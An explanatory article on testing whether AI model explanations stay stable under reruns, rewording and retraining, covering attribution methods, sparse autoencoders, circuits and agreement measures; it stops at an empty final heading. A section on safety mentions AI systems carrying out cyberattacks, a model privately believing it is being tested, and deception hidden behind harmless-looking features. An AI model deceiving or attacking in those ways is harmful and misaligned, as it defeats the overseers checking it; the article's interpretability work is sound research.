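# Consistency tests for model explanations: input invariance and seed invariance

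## What a model explanation is and why it should be stable

A model explanation is an account of why an AI model behaved as it did. It may identify which parts of the input mattered, which internal quantities carried the relevant information, or which internal pathways produced the output. Modern AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Engineers choose the training procedure that adjusts these weights, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and people learn almost nothing by reading the weights directly. Researchers therefore rely on explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model, and usually an input, and return an explanation.

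Explanations can seldom be checked against a known correct answer. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and noted that a ground truth would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was meant to supply. Consistency tests are one way to evaluate explanations without a ground truth. The tester changes something that the explanation should not depend on, such as the phrasing of a prompt or the random numbers used in the analysis, then runs the method again and checks whether the explanation has changed.

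### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "dog". A saliency map, one of the oldest attributions for images, is a heat-map over the photograph that shows how fast the classifier's score for "dog" would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. If the bright region covers the snow behind the animal, the developer has some reason to suspect that the classifier relies on backgrounds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, point out that such maps show which regions influence the prediction, but not how the network represents those pixels and uses them from layer to layer.

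Other explanations concern the inside of the network. A language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment (a "token") of a text, passes the text through a stack of layers. At each layer and each position it computes a list of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary. For an activation *h* it finds an approximation

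*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

where each *d* is a dictionary item, each *z* is the strength with which that item is present, and nearly all the strengths are zero. A feature is one such dictionary item, a direction in activation space to which someone then gives a meaning. (Work on attributions often uses the same word for a part of the input.) One example in the survey is a feature for words that start with the letter S. The meaning comes from a separate step, in which a person or a language model inspects the texts that activate the feature and writes a label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that such short labels are useful only if we know how reliable and truthful they are, so an SAE explanation can go wrong in the dictionary or in the labelling.

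A circuit is a small part of a model's internal connections said to carry out a particular task. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later, the model predicts "Lovelace". In a small two-layer model, the circuit consists mainly of two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Lovelace" contains information about "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer uses that information to find "Lovelace" and raise its probability.

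Some recent explanations are descriptions in ordinary words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The first describes an activation, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line, the descriptions already included "rabbit", which suggests that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

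The NLAs in that work recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cautions that this score only compares lists of numbers, so a good score does not show that any sentence in the description is true.

### What a seed controls

Computers generate "random" numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. When engineers train a model, the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two training runs that differ only in the seed produce networks with different weights, even if the networks perform about equally well.

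Many explanation methods have seeds of their own. Training an SAE or an NLA involves its own starting values and data order, and researchers have begun to report the resulting variation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one NLA design with two seeds and gives the results as a mean and a range. Even after training, the NLA's describing model samples its words at random. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled at a setting that preserves this randomness, so a second description of the same activation can differ from the first. A plain saliency map has no random step, so getting the same scores on a rerun is not evidence in its favour.

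Changing the explanation method's seed does not change the model, but retraining the model with a new seed produces a different model, which may compute its outputs differently.

An explanation is input invariant if it stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't affect the model's computation, and seed invariant if it stays the same when only a random seed changes. Few explanations pass either test perfectly, so researchers measure stability, which is how closely explanations agree when they are produced under changes that should not matter. For explanations made up of separate items, a common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two circuits of ten connections each, with six in common, score 6/14, or about 0.43.

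Stability is distinct from faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Barez and colleagues list the two as separate dimensions of evaluation. Dembinsky and colleagues ask that similar cases receive similar explanations and that repeated runs agree, and they separately require that the explanation reflect the model's true reasoning. They sorted the measures in the literature into 41 groups, of which 18 directly address faithfulness and only two address agreement between repeated runs.

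### The argument for stability

Whoever offers an explanation of a model claims that it describes a computation. Call that computation *C*, and let *N* stand for everything else that enters the analysis, such as the method's seed, its settings and the incidental wording of the input. The explanation *E* is then the output of some procedure *g*:

*E* = *g*(*C*, *N*)

If *E* changes when *N* changes and the computation *C* stays fixed, the difference must have come from *N*. The explanation then partly reflects the seed, the settings or the wording, although its author presented it as a description of the model.

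The argument is valid, and nearly all the difficulty is in holding *C* fixed. If a new phrasing leads the model to compute something else, a faithful explanation should change too.

Even if a model's computation is fixed, two different explanations of it can both be true, so one could still defend an unstable explanation. Barez and colleagues note that several mechanisms may jointly produce one behaviour, so two circuit searches might each recover a real pathway. This defence supports the claim that a given pathway contributes to the behaviour, but not the stronger claim that the pathway is *the* mechanism, since another run would have supported the same claim about a different one.

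A related possibility is non-identifiability, where several different explanations satisfy the chosen criteria equally well, however much data there is. For this reason, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gofurther and denies that a network has a single correct explanation, because the right kind of description depends on its purpose. The paper argues that instability still matters, because once a researcher has fixed the task and the range of candidate explanations, the best candidate is the one with the lowest error for that system and task. Scatter between runs then counts as uncertainty about the answer, which the paper says researchers should report as they would report confidence intervals in a clinical trial.

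### Two assumptions behind the tests

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined how NLP researchers tested for faithfulness. They found no consistent formal definition of it, only a collection of tests, which they traced to a few unstated assumptions. Consistency tests rely on two of these assumptions.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. A tester relies on this assumption when they retrain a model with a new seed and expect the explanation to stay the same.

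The *prediction assumption* is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Tests that paraphrase a prompt or alter an image imperceptibly rely on this assumption.

Each assumption runs in two directions. Identical reasoning almost trivially leads to identical predictions, but the tests rely on the weaker converse, inferring identical reasoning from identical predictions. Barez and colleagues deny that this inference is safe, because two models with the same input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one using robust cues and the other brittle shortcuts. The prediction assumption can fail in the same way. Suppose a loan model consists of a series of yes-or-no questions,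 and two applicants' incomes differ by one euro but fall on either side of a threshold. The model may reject the first applicant for her debts and the second for her short employment history. The correct explanations then differ even though the inputs and decisions are nearly identical.

Jacovi and Goldberg presented these assumptions as the working definitions that the field already used, and left the debate about their merits to later work. They also judged them nearly impossible to satisfy in full. Rerunning the explanation method with only its seed changed is the cleanest consistency test because it relies on neither assumption. The model and the input stay the same, so the computation does too, and any disagreement between runs must come from the method.

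Jacovi and Goldberg add that the prediction assumption is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it. One pair of similar cases with conflicting explanations can disprove it, while a proof would require checking a very large number of cases, perhaps the entire input space. They also warn against giving single counterexamples too much weight, because explanations are approximations that lose information, and every method will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They would rather researchers measured how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. The same advice suits stability, because a rate of disagreement over many cases is more informative than one striking failure.

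### Reliability and validity

Statisticians call a measurement reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures the right thing. The same distinction applies to model explanations. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but wrong, since a person who weighs 70 kilograms will read 72 every time. Suppose the same person steps on a second scale five times and reads 68, 71, 73, 69 and 69. The average happens to be exactly right, but no single reading deserves much trust.

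Repeated weighing can reveal the second scale's random error but not the first scale's constant error. Each reading is the sum of the true weight, a constant error and a random error. Subtracting one reading from another cancels the true weight and the constant error, leaving only the random errors. A consistency test compares explanations in the same way. It can show that an explanation varies with the seed or the wording, but it can't detect a mistake that every run repeats.

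Explanation methods sometimes make the same mistake on every run. Barez and colleagues describe how an SAE feature for words that start with S may fail to respond to "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Running the same SAE on the same text again will reproduce the gap. A more extreme case would be a method that highlighted the centre of every photograph, whatever the classifier did. It would pass any stability test but explain nothing, and detecting the problem would take a different control, such as running the method on a network with scrambled weights.

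Inspecting explanations by eye is a poor substitute for such controls. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

### Explanations as evidence about safety

These distinctions matter in practice when someone uses an explanation to decide whether a model is safe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's researchers now do this. Developers have mostly looked for misbehaviour by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Investigations of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, also often depend on what the model was "thinking"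 when it acted.

NLA descriptions have served as evidence of this kind. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. In this case, the team could confirm the explanation by checking the training data.

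The same audit used NLAs to look for signs that the model believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so the team checked whether the signs varied as expected. They found the signs more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after they rewrote the test inputs to be more realistic. This method is the counterpart of a consistency test because it checks whether the explanation changes when it should. Both checks become more important as explanations become harder to confirm directly.

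An unstable explanation can be especially harmful when it reassures people. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. They worry that features with harmless labels may be causing the deception. The team's result may also depend on the random seed, since SAEs trained with different seeds can produce substantially different dictionaries. Training with another seed might have given the team a different 1,000 features to examine, and unless they try it, they cannot tell how much their result depends on the model and how much on the seed.

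## Deciding which changes an explanation should ignore

Suppose a language model sorts a company's customer emails and sends "I was charged twice, please refund me" to the billing team. An analyst runs an attribution method and reports that "refund" was the decisive word. She could mean only that "refund" raised this model's billing score for this email. She could also mean that the model relies on requests for money back, however customers phrase them, or that any model trained on the company's emails will learn to do so.

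A change is a fair test of a claim if the claim, as worded, must hold both before and after the change. Retraining the model is therefore a fair test of the analyst's broadest claim but not of her narrowest, which concerns one set of weights. The four changes below are ordered from the strictest test, where there are the fewest legitimate reasons for the explanation to change, to the most lenient.

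### Rerunning the method

The strictest test changes only the method's seed and keeps the model and the email the same. LIME, a widely used attribution method, deletes random words from a text to make many variants, records the model's output probability for each, and fits a linear formula whose weights become the words' scores. A new seed produces different variants and so slightly different scores. If "refund" ranks first in one run and "charged" in the next, the analyst has no basis for calling either word decisive. Every version of her claim must pass this test, because each covers this model and this email.

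A small sample of variants gives noisy scores even for a word with a large effect, so an explanation can fail the test when "refund" was important. A larger sample may make the ranking of words consistent.

### Replacing the model with an equivalent one

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if they produce equal outputs for every input, even if they compute them differently. They propose that an attribution method should give identical attributions for two such networks, a requirement they call implementation invariance. They argue that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, and that this definition doesn't refer to the steps in between. They add that the requirement matters in practice because a network with more parameters than it needs can represent one function with several sets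 of weights, and which set training reaches may depend on the starting values.

Their example uses two small networks, where ReLU(*z*) stands for *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise:

*f* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))

*g* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when *x*₁ is below 1, and both networks output 0 in that range. So *f* and *g* are the same function.

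The paper's own method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a neutral baseline to the input. For each input variable, it averages the slope of the output along the line and multiplies by how much that variable changes. With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), both networks output 0 for the first half of the line. In the second half, the slope is 1 for *x*₁ and −1 for *x*₂. The attributions for both networks are therefore 3 × ½ = 1.5 for *x*₁ and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 for *x*₂, which add up to the output, 1.

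DeepLIFT, an older method, compares only the two ends of the line, but at each step inside the network. In *f*, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so half of the change gets through the ReLU. The inputs move that sum by 3 and −1, which gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. In *g*, the sum rises from 0 to 1 and all of the change gets through, which gives attributions of 2 and −1. The scores differ although the function is the same, so they cannot both measure how much *x*₁ contributes to the function's output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP satisfies implementation invariance, while layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, violates it, as DeepLIFT does.

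*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) defends methods of this kind by pointing out that they treat a prediction as messages passing through the network, so the network's structure affects the result by design. This defence is reasonable if an analyst presents the scores as a description of that structure, but it doesn't help if she uses them to tell a customer how much each word mattered to the decision.

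Claims about internal mechanisms don't require implementation invariance. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two systems that do modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. One system stores a separate answer for every pair of numbers in a table, and the other applies a single shared rule. Their predictions and confidence are identical, but a circuit explanation that described both the same way would be wrong about at least one of them. An engineer can alter one stored answer without changing the rest, while altering the shared rule changes many answers together. Lžičař counts the independent ways in which small changes to each system can alter its predictions, and finds *p*²(*p* − 1) for the table and *p* − 1 for the rule, or 100 and 4 when *p* = 5.

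The count also depends on which changes the researcher allows. For one trained network, the count was 100 when all its weights could vary and 4 when Lžičař allowed only the changes a shared rule would permit. Anyone making a claim about "the mechanism" therefore has to specify which interventions the claim covers.

### Rewording the input

The analyst's second claim was that the model relies on refund requests, however customers phrase them. To test this, a colleague rewrites the email as "You billed me twice and I'd like my money back". The model still chooses the billing team, but the attribution method now ranks "billed" first. Researchers have often treated such results as evidence that the method is unreliable.

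Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object that the model's reasoning may have changed, and a faithful method should then give a different explanation. An unchanged label is poor evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, because a classifier reduces a long calculation to a choice between a few options. With two options, even random reasoning would give the same label half the time. Neural networks are also known to be sensitive to tiny changes in their input. Some of these changes flip the label, and others probably alter the reasoning without changing the label. A tester who searches for texts with the same label but a different explanation will tend to find these cases, and will then count correct explanations as failures of the method.

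To show that this happens, Ju and colleagues built a classifier whose evidence is visible. Its first part selects about 20 per cent of the words in a film review, and its second part uses only those words to decide whether the review is positive. The researchers then swapped words for near-synonyms, searching for versions that kept the label but changed the selection. When they changed 10 per cent of the words, 31.8 per cent of the reviews had a version for which the classifier selected none of the same words, even counting synonyms as matches. When they changed 20 per cent, 50.5 per cent of the reviews did. The experiment used no attribution method, so the differences can only have come from the classifier.

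These figures come from a deliberate search for the worst case, so they don't measure how often ordinary rewording changes a model's reasoning. A classifier limited to a fifth of the words may also switch between equally good clues more readily than one that can use them all. But the objection requires only that rewording can change a model's reasoning, and the experiment shows that it can. Differently worded prompts for the same task can also trigger different circuits in language models.

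The objection is a better defense of the method than of the analyst's claim that the model relies on the same thing however customers phrase the request. If the model's reasoning changed with the wording, her claim is false, and if the method failed, she has lost her evidence for it. Someone has to show that the computation stayed the same only if they want to blame the method.

### Checking more than the label

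The natural reply to the objection is to check more than the label. In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) note that a small change to the input can move the output probabilities without changing the label. If the probability of "billing" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, a method such as LIME, which works from those probabilities, may well give different scores.

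Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, turn this into a measurement. Let *e* and *e*′ be the explanations before and after a small change to the input, and *h* and *h*′ the model's raw output scores. Among changes that keep the label, their Relative Output Stability is the largest value of

‖(*e* − *e*′) / *e*‖ ÷ ‖*h* − *h*′‖

where ‖ ‖ denotes the size of a list of numbers, and a small minimum for the divisor prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a high value means that the explanation is unstable, since it moved a lot while the output hardly moved. A companion measure divides by the relative change in the model's activations instead, to allow for a model that reaches the same label by another route. In a toy network that separated two classes of points, slightly shifted copies of a point all kept its label, yet the activations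 for some of them resembled those of the other class.

Neither measure proves that the computation stayed the same. Different computations can produce equal probabilities, and activations can change without affecting the answer, for instance by recording which synonym the customer used. A large but irrelevant change in the activations increases the divisor, which can make an unstable method look stable. The measures are most informative when the explanation changes greatly while the output and the activations barely change, which is strong evidence against the method. If all three change substantially, the test is inconclusive.

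Tang and colleagues tested whether unstable explanations come from the model or from the explanation method. They added noise either to the model's internal representations of the words or to its output probabilities, and compared explanations from LIME and two methods based on Shapley values. Noise inside the model changed the ranking of the words, while noise on the probabilities barely changed it. They concluded that the model is probably the main source of instability. This inference is weak if each variant of a text received the same noise. In that case, the noise would only shift and rescale the probabilities, and a linear fit to them would rank the words in the same order, so the experiment could not have detected an unstable method.

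Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods on models made robust to small input changes and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both precautions make it more likely that the model's reasoning stayed the same, but the results may not apply to ordinary models or difficult cases.

### Retraining the model: two inputs that are always equal

Retraining with a new seed is the most lenient of the four changes. Suppose a lender records two incomes for each applicant, one stated on the form and one from the tax office, and the two are always equal in the training data. One training run could produce a model that uses the stated income as its score, and another a model that uses the tax-office income. The models give the same scores on data like the training data, but they are not functionally equivalent. If an applicant states an income of 5 (in tens of thousands of euros) and the tax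 office has 3, the first model gives a score of 5 and the second gives 3.

The explanations should therefore differ, but whether they do depends on the method. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output among the model's inputs. Each input's value is the change in expected output when that input is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time. Of the two common versions, the interventional one fills in unrevealed inputs independently of the revealed ones, while the observational one fills them in with values that occur alongside the revealed ones in the data.

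For example, an applicant's stated and tax-office incomes might both be 4 when the average is 2. For a linear model, the interventional value of an input is its weight multiplied by its difference from the average. The stated-income model gives 2 to the stated income and 0 to the tax-office income, and the tax-office model gives the reverse. In the observational version, revealing either income also reveals the other, so the expected score rises from 2 to 4 at the first step and stays there. Whichever income comes first gets the full credit of 2. Averaging over both orders gives each income 1 in both models.

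| Model | Interventional (stated, tax office) | Observational (stated, tax office) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated-income model | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Tax-office model | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The observational values do not change under retraining, but they are wrong about what either model uses. They would also hide from the lender a serious weakness in the stated-income model, which applicants can fool by lying on the form. Sundararajan and colleagues rule out these values with another axiom, which requires a score of zero for any input the function does not depend on. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) derives the interventional version differently, by treating the inputs as causes of the output.

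Interventional values evaluate the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. This is one objection to them, but in the lender's case those combinations are the dishonest applications, which the lender needs to know about.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and observational values should depend on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model uses. On real loan data, changing the inputs ranked highest by interventional values lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those ranked highest by observational values. A biologist, by contrast, may train a model only to find which genes affect a drug response. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. Observational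 values spread credit over correlated genes, which helped because which of them a single model relies on is partly accidental.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a general version of the two-income problem. They call a ranking of inputs faithful if it follows the model's own attributions, stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs. Suppose a ranking has all three properties and places stated income above tax-office income. Stability requires the same order for the tax-office model, but faithfulness to that model requires the opposite order. Placing tax-office income on top leads to the same contradiction.

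The proof requires only that training can produce models that rank the two inputs in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues show that these opposite rankings are inevitable under broad conditions when the inputs play interchangeable roles in the data, because swapping the inputs in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with swapped attributions. They also report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Averaging attributions over many retrained models produces a tie between the two incomes. The tie correctly describes what the training procedure tends to produce, although neither of the lender's models treats the incomes equally.

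Retraining can refute the claim that models trained on these data rely on stated income, but not the claim that this model does. The same is true of more complex networks, since *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input.

A claim that a model gives stable explanations is incomplete unless it names the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heat-maps from three chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training. They measured the overlap of the highlighted areas with the Jaccard index. With the heat-map method LayerCAM, InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 (0.777 against 0.699), but with Grad-CAM++ the order reversed (0.643 against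 0.690). They kept only images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could still have changed how the networks reached those labels, so the overlap scores alone can't show which method followed the networks' computations more closely.

The following table matches common claims with the changes that test them fairly.

| Claim | Fair change | Meaning of failure |
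|---|---|---|
| "This input mattered most to this model in this case." | Rerun the method with a new seed | The result partly reflects the seed. The input may still matter, but this run does not establish that it matters most. |
| "The model's output, as a function of its inputs, depends this much on this input." | Substitute a model with identical outputs on every input | The score includes details of the implementation. |
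| "This model uses this internal mechanism." | Rerun the method with a new seed. An equivalent model is not a fair substitute. | The evidence does not single out this mechanism, though it may be one of several at work. |
| "The model relies on this, however the request is worded." | Reword the input, and compare output probabilities and activations as well as labels | The general claim loses its support. If probabilities and activations barely moved, suspect the method; if they moved, the model may have changed its reasoning. |
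| "Models trained this way rely on this input." | Retrain the model with a new seed | The claim does not hold for the training procedure, or the method is unreliable. Each explanation may still be right about its own model. |

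## Measuring how far two explanations agree

Explanations from before and after a fair change are rarely identical, so the tester needs a number for how close they are. The result can depend on which measure the tester chooses. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested methods that compress each case in a dataset to a few numbers, and averaged the results over 100 repeats on slightly altered data. A deep autoencoder was the most stable method when they compared each case's nearest neighbours, but the least stable when they compared the clusters of cases.

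In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) found at least 15 measures in use for comparing sets of selected inputs, and warned that researchers may end up choosing whichever one makes their own method look stable. Testers can avoid this by choosing the measure before they see the results, based on the claim they want to test.

### Rankings, sets and directions

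Suppose three LIME runs with different seeds rank five words of the refund email by importance.

| Word | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| charged | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| twice | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| please | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| me | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The usual measure for rankings is Spearman's rank correlation,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*δ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of items and *δ* is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and 0 on average for random ones. Runs A and B score 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and so do runs A and C. But A and B disagree about which word was decisive, while A and C differ only on the two least important words. For a claim about the most important word, a better choice is average overlap, one of the measures that Gan and colleagues used. It takes the share of words that two runs have in common among their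 top one, top two, top three and so on, and averages these shares. Over all five words, A and B score 0.8 and A and C score 0.95.

The Jaccard index suits explanations made up of unordered items, such as the connections (edges) in a circuit. Researchers also apply it to the top *k* items of a ranking, where it is sensitive to the cut-off. A word that slips from tenth to eleventh place drops out of the top ten even if its score has barely changed.

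The standard measure of agreement between directions, such as SAE features, is cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖). It is 1 when the two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. To compare two dictionaries, a researcher must first match each feature in one with its counterpart in the other.

Cosine similarity also requires each coordinate to have the same meaning in both lists of numbers. This holds for two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model, but usually not for two models trained with different seeds. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained an image classifier with three seeds and correlated each coordinate of its activations across the resulting networks. The average correlation was 0.003. They then used half of the test images to find the rotation or reflection that best mapped one network's activations onto another's.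 With this mapping applied, the correlation on the other half was 0.813. The first correlation was low because the networks had learned much the same thing in different coordinates.

### Summarising several runs

With *K* runs, the general summary is the mean agreement over all pairs,

*S* = (2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))) Σ *a*(*E*ᵢ, *E*ⱼ), summed over pairs with *i* < *j*

where *a* is whichever measure suits the explanations. Barez and colleagues define agreement across seeds in this way. For the three LIME runs, the rank correlations are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so *S* is 0.87.

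Different patterns of agreement can produce the same mean pairwise score. If five of ten circuit searches return one circuit and the other five return another with no edges in common, 20 of the 45 pairs score 1 and the rest score 0, for a mean of 0.44. Ten circuits that all overlap moderately could have the same mean. In the first case, the model may have two separate pathways. Listing the pairwise scores, or the share of runs in which each edge appears, distinguishes the two cases.

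The mean agreement between explanations can be much higher than the agreement between a typical pair. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran thousands of circuit searches on GPT-2 small, an early language model, for one sentence-completion task, varying the settings within the range of published practice. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.14, but the median was 0.04, because a minority of similar pairs pulled up the mean.

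### Agreement expected by chance

Some agreement is luck. Suppose two runs each pick *k* edges at random from the *E* edges of a model. Each edge in the second set has a probability of *k*/*E* of being in the first set too, so the sets share *k*²/*E* edges on average. Together they contain 2*k* − *k*²/*E* distinct edges. The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

(*k*²/*E*) / (2*k* − *k*²/*E*) = *k* / (2*E* − *k*)

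The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages. Mahale counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and the median circuit had 200. For two random circuits of that size, the formula gives 200/64,782, or 0.0031, which corresponds to one or two shared edges. For two runs that each pick 5 words out of 10, it gives 0.33 (the exact value is 0.35). A Jaccard index of 0.35 would be far above chance for the circuits but no better than chance for the words.

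A correction for chance puts both cases on one scale. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an index for sets of equal size:

(*s* − *k*²/*E*) / (*k* − *k*²/*E*)

where *s* is the number of shared items. Identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0 on average. Two five-word sets with three words in common have a Jaccard index of 0.43, but a corrected score of only (3 − 2.5)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.2. Nogueira and colleagues extended the index to runs that select different numbers of items, and proved that their version equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters.

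Yes-or-no judgements need the same correction. Two circuits that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly will agree on 82 per cent of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Mahale's circuits were right about equally often, but on different examples. They agreed on 60 per cent of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two raters, was only 0.015.

All these measures treat "charged" and "billed" as completely different words, so some researchers give partial credit for similar items. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several such measures on all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven items. The measure without a correction for chance gave very different results from the others, so measures that give partial credit still need that correction.

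Beating chance is a weak result. Mahale's mean of 0.14 is about 45 times the chance level for the median circuit size, but two 200-edge circuits with that score share only 49 edges, about a quarter of each. Random edges are also an easy baseline, because a search that always favoured edges near the model's output would beat them without finding anything about the task. Drawing the random edges from the same layers as the discovered circuit makes the baseline harder to beat.

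### Explanations of different sizes

A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit has a Jaccard index of 0.01 with it, although the two do not conflict. Pooling explanations of different sizes can also reverse a comparison. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how large the circuit was, then counted how often two circuits produced different statements. When all sizes were pooled, the discovered circuits disagreed in 73 per cent of pairs, compared with 68 per cent for random circuits of matching sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits disagreed less often than the random ones, in 27 per cent of pairs compared with 42 per cent.

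The pooled comparison was misleading because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component of the model. All the large random circuits therefore produced the same statement, which made random circuits look consistent. Testers should compare explanations of equal size, or at least report results separately for each size.

### Stable averages that hide unstable details

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher scores how well the labels of four SAE features predict when those features are active, then repeats the scoring with a new seed.

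| Feature label | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dates | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| French text | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| legal terms | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| insults | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Mean** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

The mean score is the same in both runs, but the two best labels in run 1 are the two worst in run 2, and the rank correlation is −0.6. Anyone who used these scores to decide which features to monitor would choose different features after each run.

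The intraclass correlation (ICC) is designed for repeated ratings like these. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between items:

ICC = *V*(between items) / (*V*(between items) + *V*(within items))

Researchers estimate this share from MSB, which measures how far the items' averages differ, and MSW, which measures how far scores for the same item differ. With *K* runs, the estimate is (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (*K* − 1)MSW). In the table, MSB is 0.027 and MSW is 0.08, so the estimate is −0.5. The true share cannot be negative, but the estimate is negative when MSW exceeds MSB.

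Changes in level also affect the ICC, but not a rank correlation. If run 2 had scored every label 0.2 below run 1, the rank correlation would be 1 but the ICC only 0.74. The ICC is therefore the better choice when the score itself matters, for example when a researcher keeps only labels above 0.6. However, the same noise gives a lower ICC when the items' scores are more alike.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found this problem in real scores of SAE labels. One language model wrote the labels, and another used each label to guess which texts would activate the feature. For features of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the mean score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but the ICC was only 0.15. Part of this variation may be legitimate, because a feature can have a clearer meaning in one kind of text than in another.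 That doesn't explain the result for new random samples from a single collection, where the ICC was 0.18. The ten best-scoring features on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as random choices would.

### How many runs are enough

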